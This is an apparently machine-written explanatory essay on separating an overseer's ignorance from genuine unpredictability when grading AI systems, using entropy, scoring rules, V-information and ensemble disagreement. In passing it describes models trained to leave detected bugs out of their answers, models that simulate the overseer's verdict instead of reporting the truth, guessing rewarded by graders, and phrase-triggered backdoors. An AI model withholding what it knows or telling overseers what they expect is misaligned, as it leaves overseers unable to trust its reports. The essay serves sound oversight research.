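# Telling an overseer's ignorance apart from genuine unpredictability in the oversight of AI systems

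## Two reasons for an overseer to be unsure

An overseer is the person, group or automated judge whose assessments developers use to train or evaluate an AI model, and a label is the verdict the overseer attaches to a question or an answer. Overseers are often unsure, for two reasons. Sometimes they could in principle have information, or the ability to use it, that they lack. This is ignorance, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. The other reason is unpredictability, or aleatoric uncertainty, where the doubt would remain whatever anyone managed to learn in time.

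Take two questions. Will this coin land heads when someone tosses it tomorrow? Does this program, forty thousand lines long, contain a subtle bug? Suppose an honest overseer answers 50% to both. Nobody can improve on that figure for the coin, and the model under oversight has no better estimate either. With the program, the overseer has read as much as time allowed, found some of it suspicious, and cannot tell. But the model, while working through the code, has noticed that one function reads a value before another has finished writing it. The bug is there and the model has the information to say so. (To say that a model "knows" something is shorthand for this: it holds information that it could use to answer, whatever it then prints.)

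The coin and the program both get 50% on a grading sheet, but they call for opposite responses. The overseer should accept the uncertainty about the coin and plan for both outcomes. For the program, the overseer should find out what information the model has by asking it, having it point to the faulty line, or writing a test that would trigger the fault.

A model's own doubt can also come from either ignorance or genuine unpredictability. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that writes "Vänern is the largest lake in the country of Finland" while giving the word "Finland" a probability of only 5%. The low probability is a warning, because the only right answer is "Sweden" and the model seems to lack it. The same 5% on the word "lakes" in "Sweden has beautiful lakes" is harmless, because "landscapes"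 or "cities" would have done just as well.

An overseer's situation depends on whether anyone can know the answer in time, whether the overseer has it, and whether the model has it. If nobody can know the answer in time, neither the overseer nor the model has it, so only five of the eight combinations are possible.

| Can anyone know in time? | Does the overseer know? | Does the model know? | Example | Fitting response |
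|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The capital of France | Confirm the answer |
| Yes | Yes | No | A detail of the overseer's own unpublished work | Correct the model |
| Yes | No | Yes | The bug the model has noticed | Find out what the model knows |
| Yes | No | No | A bug both have missed, which a week of testing would expose | Investigate |
| No | No | No | Tomorrow's coin toss | Accept the uncertainty |

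An overseer who looks only at their own doubt cannot tell the noticed bug from the missed bug, or either of them from the coin. ("Can know" also needs a qualifier, known by whom and by what means, before anyone can use it strictly.)

### How a judgement becomes a training signal

The confusion matters especially because an overseer's verdict shapes the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions and answer questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which rates how good any piece of text is with a single number. In the last step, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more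 likely. The reward model replaces human judgment in this step, so people need never read most of the answers, and Lambert warns that it is at best a proxy for what developers want.

When a program can check an answer, such as a sum or code that must pass tests, developers can use the check as the reward. The overseer no longer grades the answers but is still part of the process, since somebody had to write the answer key.

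A preference label records which answer the overseer liked better, but not why the overseer hesitated. If overseers split evenly between two answers, the reward model learns to score the two about equally, whether the overseers split because the outcome was unpredictable or because none of them could follow the code.

### What each mistake costs

Suppose first that the overseer treats the program like the coin. The overseer labels it "unclear", and the program ships with the bug. The damage to training may be worse. An answer that names the faulty function gets no more reward than one that says the matter is impossible to determine, and it gets less if the overseer finds the confident claim presumptuous. Over many examples, this can train the model to leave bugs it has detected out of its answers.

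Suppose the overseer treats the coin like the program, assuming that a capable model must know the answer and only needs to be pressed for it. Under plain right-or-wrong grading, "heads" earns half a point on average and "nobody can know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove more generally, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that when a grader gives no credit for abstaining, guessing never scores worse than admitting ignorance, however poor the guess. They give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

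Penalising wrong answers can make abstaining better than guessing. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L). With L = 3 the threshold is 75%, and guessing "heads" on a fair coin toss loses one point on average. Few tests have worked this way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

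Human graders may also push models towards sounding confident. Earlier research observed that people tend to rate confident-sounding answers higher whether or not they are correct. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this observation to design an artificial reward that counts words such as "certainly" and "definitely". The reward is a crude laboratory device, but an overseer who cannot check an answer has little besides its tone to judge it by.

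### Putting numbers on doubt

The 50% on the program describes the overseer's uncertainty, since the program either has the bug or lacks it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* notes that several fields model states of opinion as subjective probabilities, and learning as the updating of those probabilities. On this reading, the overseer can assign 50% and the model 99% to the same program having the bug without either having reasoned badly, because they have different information.

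**Entropy** measures how much uncertainty a probability expresses, in bits. For a yes-or-no question with probability p of "yes", it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At 50%, each term contributes half a bit, so the entropy is 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no question can have. At 95%, the terms are 0.070 and 0.216, for a total of 0.286 bits. At 99% the total is 0.081 bits, and at certainty it is zero. For the overseer, the entropy is 1 bit for both the coin and the program, so the overseer cannot tell them apart by entropy alone.

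**Mutual information** can tell the two apart, at least in theory. It is the average amount, in bits, by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose there are many programs like this one, half of them buggy, and the overseer gives each a 50% chance of having a bug. The model gives half of them a 99% chance and the rest a 1% chance, and its probabilities are accurate. Learning the model's probability for a program would reduce the overseer's uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.081, so the mutual information between the model's probability and the presence of a bug is 0.919 bits. This is the knowledge gap, the part of the overseer's uncertainty that would disappear if the overseer knew what the model knows. For the coin, the model's probability is always 50%, so learning it changes nothing and the mutual information is zero.

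The gap leads to worse decisions. Suppose releasing a buggy program means a loss of 100 and holding back any program for a rewrite means a loss of 20. An overseer who puts the chance of a bug at 50% for every program should hold them all back, since releasing one would lose 50 on average. An overseer who has the model's figures can hold back the programs with a 99% chance of a bug and release those with a 1% chance. This lowers the average loss to 10.5, whereas no report from the model could improve a bet on the coin.

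All this assumes that the overseer can get the model's real probabilities and that they are trustworthy, which depends on **calibration**. A forecaster is calibrated if statements made with 70% confidence come true 70% of the time, and likewise at every other confidence level. Ahdritz and colleagues point to evidence that language models are often calibrated on multiple-choice questions before developers fine-tune them. When such a model gives option A a 30% probability, A is right about 30% of the time.

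An overseer's probabilities can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose half of a thousand programs are buggy. An overseer who gives each program a 50% chance of being buggy is perfectly calibrated, but those estimates don't help anyone tell which programs have bugs. A model that assigns 90% to every buggy program and 10% to every sound one is miscalibrated, since all the programs it rates at 90% are buggy, but it is far more useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* credits a 1998 paper by Joyce with the general point that one set of beliefs can be better calibrated than another that gives higher probabilities to all the truths and lower ones to all the falsehoods.

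Under a **proper scoring rule**, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). The best-known example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes a bug is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying 100%. If the score were the absolute difference instead, they would expect 0.42 by saying 70% and 0.30 by saying 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Even a proper rule rewards honesty only if forecasts are scored against what really happened. If they are scored against the overseer's verdict, the rule rewards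 predicting the verdict, and so favours a human simulator, a model that answers with what the overseer would conclude.

The **AUC** (area under the curve) measures how well a detector separates positive cases from negative ones, and it can be used for detectors meant to tell ignorance from unpredictability. It is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if a bug detector gives three buggy programs scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two sound ones 0.5 and 0.2, it ranks five of the six pairs of buggy and sound programs correctly, for an AUC of 0.83. Halving every score wouldn't change the AUC, so a high AUC doesn't show that the scores are calibrated.

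### When the answer key was wrong

Experts can no longer be assumed to know more than the models they grade, even about their own specialty. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists, each of which a leading expert could typically do in about a day or less, and gave them to AI agents. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, with web access, got 49 right. The graders had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, and subtle errors in the experts' own solutions came to light only when the graders took those problems back to them. Once the experts had corrected their work, the model's answer proved right in every one of these cases.

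These overseers had an answer key and trusted it, so their ignorance did not show up as doubt, let alone as a 50% probability. They could find errors in the key because the answers were numbers that either matched or did not, and because the people who wrote the problems could recheck the calculation. The model's disagreement with the key prompted the recheck, so this kind of check will miss any error that the model and the key share.

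The same study also includes opposite cases. The one problem that GPT-6-Astra missed asked for a differential equation that would produce a given curve, and Chandra and colleagues remark that whoever sets such a problem has information the agent lacks. Without web access, the model failed three more problems and wrongly rejected two as impossible to solve, which suggests that a model, too, can mistake its own ignorance for a limit on what anyone could know.

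Faulty keys are common in this field. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit six physics benchmarks and sort 308 apparent errors by cause. The physicists attributed 194 to a defective question or reference solution, 95 to a grader that rejected a correct answer, and 19 to the model. One automatic grader gave zero to a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18. Another question asked for an energy but had no single right answer, because it didn't specify a convention that changes the result by a factor of four. The auditor fixed the question by specifying one.

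The 19 show how little a mark of "wrong" meant on these tests. They are not the model's error rate, because for four of the six benchmarks the auditors looked only at questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt, and the model's answer to a defective question may still be wrong. Ansari and colleagues warn that a developer who optimises a model against such marks risks penalising correct reasoning and reinforcing mistakes.

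Overseers of AI research often can't check a judgement by recomputing it, as physicists can with an energy. Many proposals for supervising work that is too hard for people to judge directly split it into smaller judgements. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) objects that these proposals assume a single person can judge each piece clearly and correctly. One of its examples is how much a particular experiment reveals about whether an AI agent is scheming, that is, secretly working against its developers. The paper expects experts to disagree on some such pieces, but grants that splitting the work still helps if each piece is easier to judge than the whole. When two experts disagree about the experiment, one of them may have missed something or the evidence may leave the question open, and their verdicts alone don't show which.

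## Unpredictable for whom, and by what means

"Nobody can know" is an incomplete claim unless it specifies who is trying to find out, with what tools, and by when. Nobody can predict today how tomorrow's coin toss will land, but someone who films the coin in mid-air and has a fast enough computer might do far better than chance.

**Ignorance** is always the ignorance of a named party. **Unpredictability** is the uncertainty that a stated class of inquirers would still have with all the information and computation they could obtain before a stated deadline.

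### Hard cases

Suppose someone tosses a coin and covers it with a hand. The odds are still even, but the result now exists, and anyone allowed to lift the hand can see it. That person's uncertainty is ignorance, but for a gambler who must bet before the hand is lifted, the result is as unpredictable as it was before the toss.

People treat an outcome differently once it has been settled, even when they know no more about it than before. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ulkumen, 2011) describes an experiment in which children aged four to six put out trays to catch a block that would come through an orange door or a green one. Before the experimenter had drawn the block, most children put a tray under each door. When the experimenter had drawn it but kept it hidden, most put out only one tray, apparently relying on a guess. In another experiment, adults preferred to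 guess the roll of a die before it happened rather than after. An overseer should disregard this tendency, because what matters for a decision is whether anyone can get the fact before the decision is due.

A distant digit of pi is a stranger case, because no observation is missing. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) considers the claim that the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow doubt about this claim, because the digit follows from the definition of pi and the theory assumes that reasoners are certain of everything their beliefs imply. A person with only a pencil is still unsure, but anyone with a computer can find the digit in moments, so the person's doubt is ignorance that comes from being unable to use the information they have. A digit too far out for any machine to compute before the deadline is unpredictable for everyone,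 although it isn't random. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before it has the resources to evaluate them. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7".

The buggy program is more like the digit than the coin, because its text already determines whether it has the bug, and the overseer has the text.

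Uncertainty about next year's election is part ignorance and part genuine unpredictability. Some voters have made up their minds but haven't been polled, and a campaign may have private polls it hasn't released. But nobody can look up a final-week scandal that hasn't happened yet. Fox and Ulkumen find the same mixture in Barack Obama's decision to raid a compound in Pakistan in 2011. Obama put the odds that Osama bin Laden was there at 55 to 45, which was doubt about a present fact, and the raid might also have failed through bad luck. Limited money makes the two harder to separate, because a pollster with a fixed budget has to stop asking voters at some point. TU Delft's *Uncertainty Classification*, a page for engineering students, gives the example of a river's width. More measurements would reduce the uncertainty, but at some point it is better to stop measuring and put a probability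 distribution on the width.

Then there are questions with more than one meaning. "Is this function safe?" might ask whether it can crash or whether an attacker can exploit it, and the answers may be yes and no. An overseer who writes 50% has described neither. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) has a separate category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether an analysis uses the right variables and categories in the first place. Before anyone can divide the uncertainty about an answer, they have to fix which question it answers. (What the asker meant is often plain ignorance, and the cure is to ask.)

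A question of taste needs the same treatment. "Is this poem better than that one?" can mean "Which would this overseer prefer on a second reading?" or "Which would most subscribers to this magazine prefer?", and someone could find out the answer to either. If half of all readers firmly prefer one poem and half firmly prefer the other, the choice of a reader picked at random tomorrow is unpredictable, even though no reader is in doubt. If the question is about nothing beyond these preferences, there is no further fact to be uncertain about, and a grade of 50% would record disagreement rather than uncertainty.

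### The argument that "irreducible" only marks where a model stops

In most of these cases unpredictability begins where somebody's means run out, which invites the suspicion that there is no such thing apart from limited means. *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the case. The post is half a joke, and the moderators later delisted it because its author had a language model draft the text, but the argument deserves an answer. It goes like this:

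1. To call uncertainty aleatoric is to say that it is irreducible, and so that the randomness is in the world and not in anyone's model of it.
2. The textbook examples are coin tosses, dice, thermal noise in sensors and turbulent air. Deterministic classical mechanics governs all of these.
3. A being with perfect measurements and unlimited computing power, known as Laplace's demon, could therefore predict every one of them.
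4. So our uncertainty about them comes from poor measurements and slow computers, and that is ignorance.
5. Quantum measurement is the only candidate left, and physicists disagree about it. On the Copenhagen interpretation the outcomes are random. On the many-worlds interpretation every outcome happens and observers merely don't know which branch they are on, while in Bohmian mechanics the particles have definite starting positions that nobody knows.

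The post concludes that the word "irreducible" reflects the level of detail at which someone stopped modelling. It accepts that engineers are right to treat the noise in a laser sensor as noise, as long as they don't take this as evidence that the noise is inherently random.

The weakest premise is that classical mechanics governs the textbook examples. One commenter on the post estimates that a forecast of the motions of atoms in a gas fails after 30 or 40 collisions if it omits the gravitational effect of moving one electron's mass by one Planck distance (a length far smaller than any atomic nucleus) at the edge of the visible universe. An air molecule collides about 6 billion times a second. Another commenter adds that chaotic systems magnify microscopic differences, including those caused by quantum randomness, into visible ones.

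Even the outcome of a coin toss may depend on quantum randomness. *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012) argues that quantum fluctuations in water jostle the molecules that open and close ion channels, the pores through which nerve cells pass charge, and that this is enough to decide the outcome. The paper offers this as a plausibility argument and says that its model of the toss surely neglects significant factors. If it is right, no one could predict tomorrow's toss even with perfect knowledge of classical mechanics.

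"Skill" is the wrong word under the deterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics either way. A predictor is a physical system, and a commenter points out that on the many-worlds view its forecasts would have to match the later measurements in every branch, which no amount of skill can make happen.

Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, conclude that "aleatoric" covers two different things. The uncertainty in a die roll is irreducible only relative to a model that doesn't track the die's exact motion, which a richer model could track. In standard quantum mechanics, the uncertainty in radioactive decay is irreducible as a matter of physical law. Some physicists reject even this, holding that all probabilities, including quantum ones, are personal degrees of belief (*FAQBism*, 2018). An overseer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the right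 response to a coin flip that nobody can predict in time is the same either way.

Engineers have long accepted the argument's conclusion without giving up the distinction. The standard reference is a paper on structural safety, *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009). *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) credits it with the argument that the division depends on the chosen model. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* cites the same paper for the reason to keep the distinction anyway, which is that an analyst who separates the two kinds of uncertainty can look for the part that more information would reduce.

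*Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses* explains that the classification depends on the model, since simpler models generally have more aleatory variability, but that it is unambiguous once someone has picked a model. If a model of ground shaking omits soil type, for example, the differences that soil makes look like chance. Data from a thousand more earthquakes won't remove them, but adding soil type to the model might. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about machine learning, where measuring an additional feature of each case can reduce uncertainty that remains when you only add more examples with the same features.

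Separating ignorance from genuine unpredictability takes work. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* examined a method for earthquake studies that requires this separation, and judged that much if not most of the effort in a study would go into handling uncertainty.

The "skill issue" argument is therefore sound against an unqualified claim that a question is unpredictable, but it doesn't refute the claim that particular people can't predict the answer with the instruments they have by a given deadline.

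### Splitting the overseer's uncertainty in three

Oversight needs a finer division than engineering does, because there are two parties and either may know something the other doesn't. Let Y be the answer, O the information the overseer has, M the information the model has, and W everything that the stated class of inquirers could obtain by the deadline. H(Y|O) is the entropy that Y still has, on average, for someone who knows O. The mutual information between Y and M for someone who already knows O is the drop in entropy that M brings:

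I(Y;M|O) = H(Y|O) − H(Y|O,M).

In the same way, for someone who knows both O and M,

I(Y;W|O,M) = H(Y|O,M) − H(Y|O,M,W).

Adding the two equations cancels H(Y|O,M), and rearranging gives

H(Y|O) = I(Y;M|O) + I(Y;W|O,M) + H(Y|O,M,W).

The three terms on the right are the **knowledge gap**, the ignorance that overseer and model share, and unpredictability. None of them can be negative, because extra information never raises entropy on average.

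For example, an overseer might assign a 50% chance of a bug to every program in a large batch, half of which are buggy. Combining the model's information with the overseer's might justify 95% for half the programs and 5% for the rest, and a full investigation might justify 99% or 1%. The entropy per program is then 1 bit for the overseer alone, 0.286 bits with the model's information added, and 0.081 bits after the investigation. The knowledge gap is therefore 0.714 bits, the shared ignorance 0.206 bits and the unpredictability 0.081 bits, which add up to 1 apart from rounding. Most of what this overseer doesn't know is already in the model, so getting it out of the model should come before a week of testing. Testing would still help, because it would reverse the model's assessment of about 4% of the programs.

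Changing the deadline moves bits between the other two terms. Suppose an hour of testing would justify a probability of 97% or 3%, a week would justify 99% or 1%, and Laplace's demon would be certain.

| What inquirers could obtain | Knowledge gap | Shared ignorance | Unpredictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour of testing | 0.714 | 0.092 | 0.194 |
| A week of testing | 0.714 | 0.206 | 0.081 |
| Everything | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 |

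The knowledge gap is the same in every row because W doesn't appear in it. Even if an overseer fully accepts the "skill issue" argument and reclassifies all unpredictability as ignorance, the model still has 0.714 bits of information that the overseer lacks. That number doesn't depend on whether anything in the world is truly random.

The formula describes an average, so on a single program the overseer may end up less sure. If an overseer is 95% confident that a program is sound and the model points out something that lowers that confidence to 50%, the entropy rises from 0.286 bits to 1 bit, but the overseer is better off for knowing.

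The knowledge gap depends on how confident the overseer is and how confident someone with both parties' information would be, which can differ from the model's own confidence. Suppose the overseer and the model are asked whether a machine is running. The overseer can see that its switch is up but doesn't know which position means "on". The model has the wiring diagram but can't see the switch. Each alone is at 50%, and together they are certain, so the knowledge gap is a full bit even though the model alone can do no better than the overseer. In the batch of programs, the 95% is the confidence that both parties' information would justify together. It equals the model's own confidence only if the model already has the overseer's relevant information.

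Bits also don't measure how useful the information is. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that two categories are too few for everything researchers want from them, and propose starting from a decision. They define uncertainty as the loss someone expects when they choose the best action by their own beliefs, and its reducible part as the amount by which new data would be expected to lower that loss. With the earlier losses of 100 for releasing a buggy program and 20 for holding any program back, the model's information lowers the average loss from 20 to 12.5, and a full investigation lowers it to 10.5. If the loss for holding a program back falls to 3, holding is better even at a 5% chance of a bug, so the model's 0.714 bits change no decision and don't reduce the average loss. The further 0.206 bits from a full investigation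 lower the chance of a bug to 1% for some programs, which makes releasing them better and cuts the average loss from 3 to 2.

### Counting the cost of computation

This is difficult to apply to a program. If the overseer has the complete code, and the code determines whether the bug is there, then H(Y|O) is zero. By the usual definition, this overseer has no uncertainty, so there is no knowledge gap either. Shannon's entropy, the kind used so far, describes a reasoner with unlimited computing power, for whom having the code is as good as having found the bug.

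Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in cipher. Given infinite computation, the messages reveal the enemy's plans, so the mutual information between messages and plans is high. Someone who can't break the cipher learns nothing from them. Xu and colleagues therefore start from a set V of prediction methods that a given party is able to use. Each method f takes some information x and returns a probability f[x](y) for every possible answer y. The V-entropy is the best average score that any method in the set can reach:

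H_V(Y|X) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

The usable information, or **V-information**, is how much knowing X lowers the V-entropy of Y: I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X). When V contains every possible method, V-entropy and V-information equal Shannon entropy and mutual information. Enlarging V never raises the V-entropy. The definition also requires that the party be free to ignore X, so V-information is never negative.

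In Shannon's theory, processing a message cannot add information to it, but processing can add usable information. Deciphering an intercepted message raises its usable information from about zero to that of the plain text. Similarly, a model might read forty thousand lines of code and name the one faulty function. A reasoner with unlimited computation would learn nothing from this that it couldn't get from the code itself, but the overseer may learn nearly everything they need.

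*Conditional probing* (2021) defines the measure that oversight needs, which is the information a party can use beyond what it already has. Its formula gives the knowledge gap as I_V(M→Y|O) = H_V(Y|O) − H_V(Y|O,M), where V is the set of methods open to the overseer. If reading the code leaves the overseer at 50%, and reading it with the model's pointer leads to 95% or 5%, the gap is again 0.714 bits, and this time the calculation is valid. The rest of the split follows by the same cancellation. An overseer with weak methods may stay unsure even with all of W available. The part of that doubt that a better-equipped inquirer could resolve counts as ignorance, and only what remains under the best methods available by the deadline counts as unpredictability.

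The gap between the two kinds of entropy is clearest with a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits that looks random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a time-bounded entropy, which limits the predictor to a fixed number of steps. It proves that a secure generator's output has almost the maximum time-bounded entropy for any observer with realistic computing time. If such a generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is at most 256 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits for an observer without the seed. Someone who has the seed can predict the whole string. The proof assumes that secure generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

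Researchers can estimate V-information from examples, and Xu and colleagues prove limits on the error, which typically shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of examples. But V-information only makes sense for a population of questions. For one fixed digit of pi, one of the ten methods of the form "always answer d" is right, so the V-entropy, which is the lowest expected loss among the allowed methods, is zero, while for digits at random positions it is above zero.

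### What the model has and what it reports

M is the information the model has, but an overseer mostly sees the model's report, R. If the model produces R from M alone, R can't contain more Shannon information about Y than M does, and it can easily contain less. In the batch of programs, the knowledge gap is 0.714 bits, and a model that always answers "impossible to determine" closes none of it. If the model instead reports "probably buggy" or "probably sound", but at random gives the opposite of what its information supports one time in ten, an overseer who knows this should put the probability of a bug at 86% after a report of "probably buggy". Such reports close 0.416 bits of the gap.

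When the overseer has limited computation, a report can also be more useful than the raw information behind it. The millions of numbers inside the model contain all of M, but they are as useless to the overseer as the enciphered message, while a sentence that names the faulty function is like the plain text. How much of the knowledge gap an overseer will recover therefore depends on whether the model's training rewards it for reporting the information it has, and can't be calculated from the size of the gap.

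### When more of the same data is worthless

The usual advice for reducing ignorance is to collect more data. In much of machine learning, epistemic uncertainty is defined accordingly, as the uncertainty that enough data would remove. Young constructs a case in which this definition fails.

Inputs are of two kinds, familiar and foreign. A hidden fair coin J has been flipped once, and the result is the label of every foreign input. The label of each familiar input is a separate fair coin flip, independent of J. All the training examples are familiar, so even after seeing a million of them, someone predicting a foreign input's label would still give each possible label a 50% chance. A single labeled foreign example would reveal J and remove the uncertainty. Software with a secret backdoor poses a similar problem. If the backdoor opens only on a particular phrase, a tester needs just one test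 to find out whether it exists, but that test has to include the phrase, however many others have been run without it.

The standard measure divides uncertainty about the label into an aleatoric part, which would remain for someone who knew J, and an epistemic part, which is the mutual information between J and the label. Young's Theorem 1 applies this measure to the construction. The aleatoric part is zero. The epistemic part is one bit however many familiar examples there are, and drops to zero with one foreign example.

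Theorem 2 adds noise. If a foreign label matches J only 90% of the time, the epistemic part is 0.531 bits, and again no amount of familiar data lowers it, but ten foreign labels bring it below 0.01 bits. Young also addresses the objection that real training data seldom exclude foreign examples altogether. If one training example in a million is foreign, ordinary data collection eventually works, but at least a quarter of the 0.531 bits remains after 780,000 examples.

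Theorem 3 shows that the measure and the definition contradict each other. The measure classifies all the uncertainty in the noiseless construction as epistemic and puts the aleatoric part at zero. But more training data never removes this uncertainty, so under the definition none of it is epistemic and it would have to be aleatoric.

The obvious reply is that "reducible" only ever meant reducible in principle, by some data. Young accepts this but says it concedes the argument, since one then has to specify which data. Young also argues that some working systems still rely on the literal reading, such as those that respond to high epistemic uncertainty by sampling more of the same data, or estimators whose formula makes uncertainty shrink as the dataset grows. The proof is short and hard to dispute, but its practical importance depends on how often the foreign cases are the important ones,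 which a constructed example can't show.

Young replaces the two classes with three. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even for someone who knew J. More examples from the same source remove sample-reducible uncertainty, but only data from a different source can reduce mechanism-reducible uncertainty.

Theorem 4 gives the exact value of one more observation Z. With D for the data already in hand, Z lowers the epistemic part by

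I(J;Z|D) − I(J;Z|Y,D),

which is what Z reveals about J, minus what Z would reveal about J to someone who already knew the answer Y. The result can be negative. Go back to the machine and its switch, and let J be the wiring, Y whether the machine is running, and Z the position of the switch. To someone who hasn't seen the switch, the wiring reveals nothing about whether the machine is running, so the full bit of uncertainty counts as aleatoric. Once they see the switch, the wiring would settle the question, and the same bit counts as epistemic. The observation has "created" a bit of ignorance, but the total uncertainty hasn't changed and the observer now knows what to look up. A rise in measured ignorance can be progress. In a continuous version of the construction, Young found that going from 2 to 32 familiar examples raised the epistemic part by about a quarter, from a very small base.

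When an overseer labels more examples, the new labels are often familiar data. Someone who can't spot a certain kind of bug may grade ten thousand more programs and be no closer to spotting it. Running the programs, or getting the model to point at the line, is a different mechanism, and one such observation may reveal the bug. The overseer's confidence figures don't expose this kind of ignorance. In Young's construction, a predictor that assigns 50% to every foreign input is perfectly calibrated over many repetitions of the hidden coin, so it passes any calibration test. Researchers also measure ignorance by the disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained models, but Young proves that the models can agree completely while the ignorance remains.

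## Measuring ignorance by disagreement, and where it fails

A single prediction of 50% doesn't show whether the predictor is ignorant or the outcome is unpredictable. Researchers who want to measure a predictor's ignorance therefore usually collect several predictions and look at how far apart they are. A developer trains the same kind of model several times, each time from a different random starting point, and asks every model in this ensemble the same question. The models have all learned from the same evidence, so they should agree if it settles the question. If they guess differently, as they may when it doesn't, their disagreement shows that the evidence was insufficient.

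The standard formula splits the ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. If the members give "yes" the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, with average p̄, then

H(p̄) = average of H(pₘ) + disagreement.

The total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction, and it is the sum of two parts. The first, which researchers read as unpredictability, is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions. This is the doubt that would remain for someone who knew which member to trust. The second part is the disagreement among members, which researchers read as ignorance. It equals the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member.

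| What the members say | Total uncertainty | Average entropy of members | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half say 0.9, half say 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Half say 0.99, half say 0.01 | 1 bit | 0.081 bits | 0.919 bits |

All three ensembles average 50%, so they can't be told apart by the average alone. A good ensemble should look like the top row when the question is about a coin toss. The bottom row might come from models that have learned conflicting rules for spotting bugs, and half of those models must be badly wrong.

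### Whose ignorance the number describes

Disagreement within an ensemble measures only its own members' ignorance. Suppose a developer trains ten copies of a language model, and all ten notice the faulty function and give 99%. Their disagreement is zero, which is correct because they aren't ignorant, but the overseer is still at 50%. Measuring the overseer's ignorance requires an ensemble of overseers, or of models of them.

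Suppose a panel of ten human reviewers checks a piece of code. If five have spotted a fault and put its probability at 99%, while the other five think the code is clean and say 1%, the disagreement is 0.919 bits, and whoever runs the panel knows it is worth asking the reviewers for their reasons. But if the code is too hard for all ten and each honestly says 50%, the disagreement is zero, as it would be for a fair coin toss. Disagreement therefore can't reveal ignorance that the whole panel shares, which is the kind that matters when a model knows more than any available overseer.

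A developer who trains one model per reviewer gets a copy of the panel that takes little effort to consult. When the developer instead trains ten reward models on everyone's pooled labels, disagreement among the models shows how well the labels determine the overseers' verdicts. If overseers reliably mark hard programs "unclear", all ten models will learn to predict "unclear" and will agree, even though the overseers couldn't judge those programs.

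### A dispute over the measure

Researchers also dispute whether disagreement is the right measure of ignorance. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, illustrates the dispute with a learner who has concluded that the chance of "yes" is either exactly 0 or exactly 1 but can't tell which. For those who define ignorance as disagreement, the learner's ignorance is at its maximum of 1 bit, because the two candidates are as far apart as possible. Others define ignorance by how many candidates remain possible. The post argues that on their view the learner's ignorance must be close to zero, since only two remain. A third group measures ignorance by how far a question lies from the training data, and would want to know that distance before giving an answer.

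The post takes its candidate-counting view from Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lists properties that a measure of ignorance ought to have. One is that ignorance should be greatest when the learner considers every chance from 0 to 1 equally plausible, the usual way to represent knowing nothing. Mutual information lacks this property. For the know-nothing learner, total entropy is 1 bit and average entropy is 0.721 bits, so mutual information, the measure of disagreement, is only 0.279 bits. A learner who has ruled out all but two possibilities scores more than three times as high as this learner, who has ruled out nothing.

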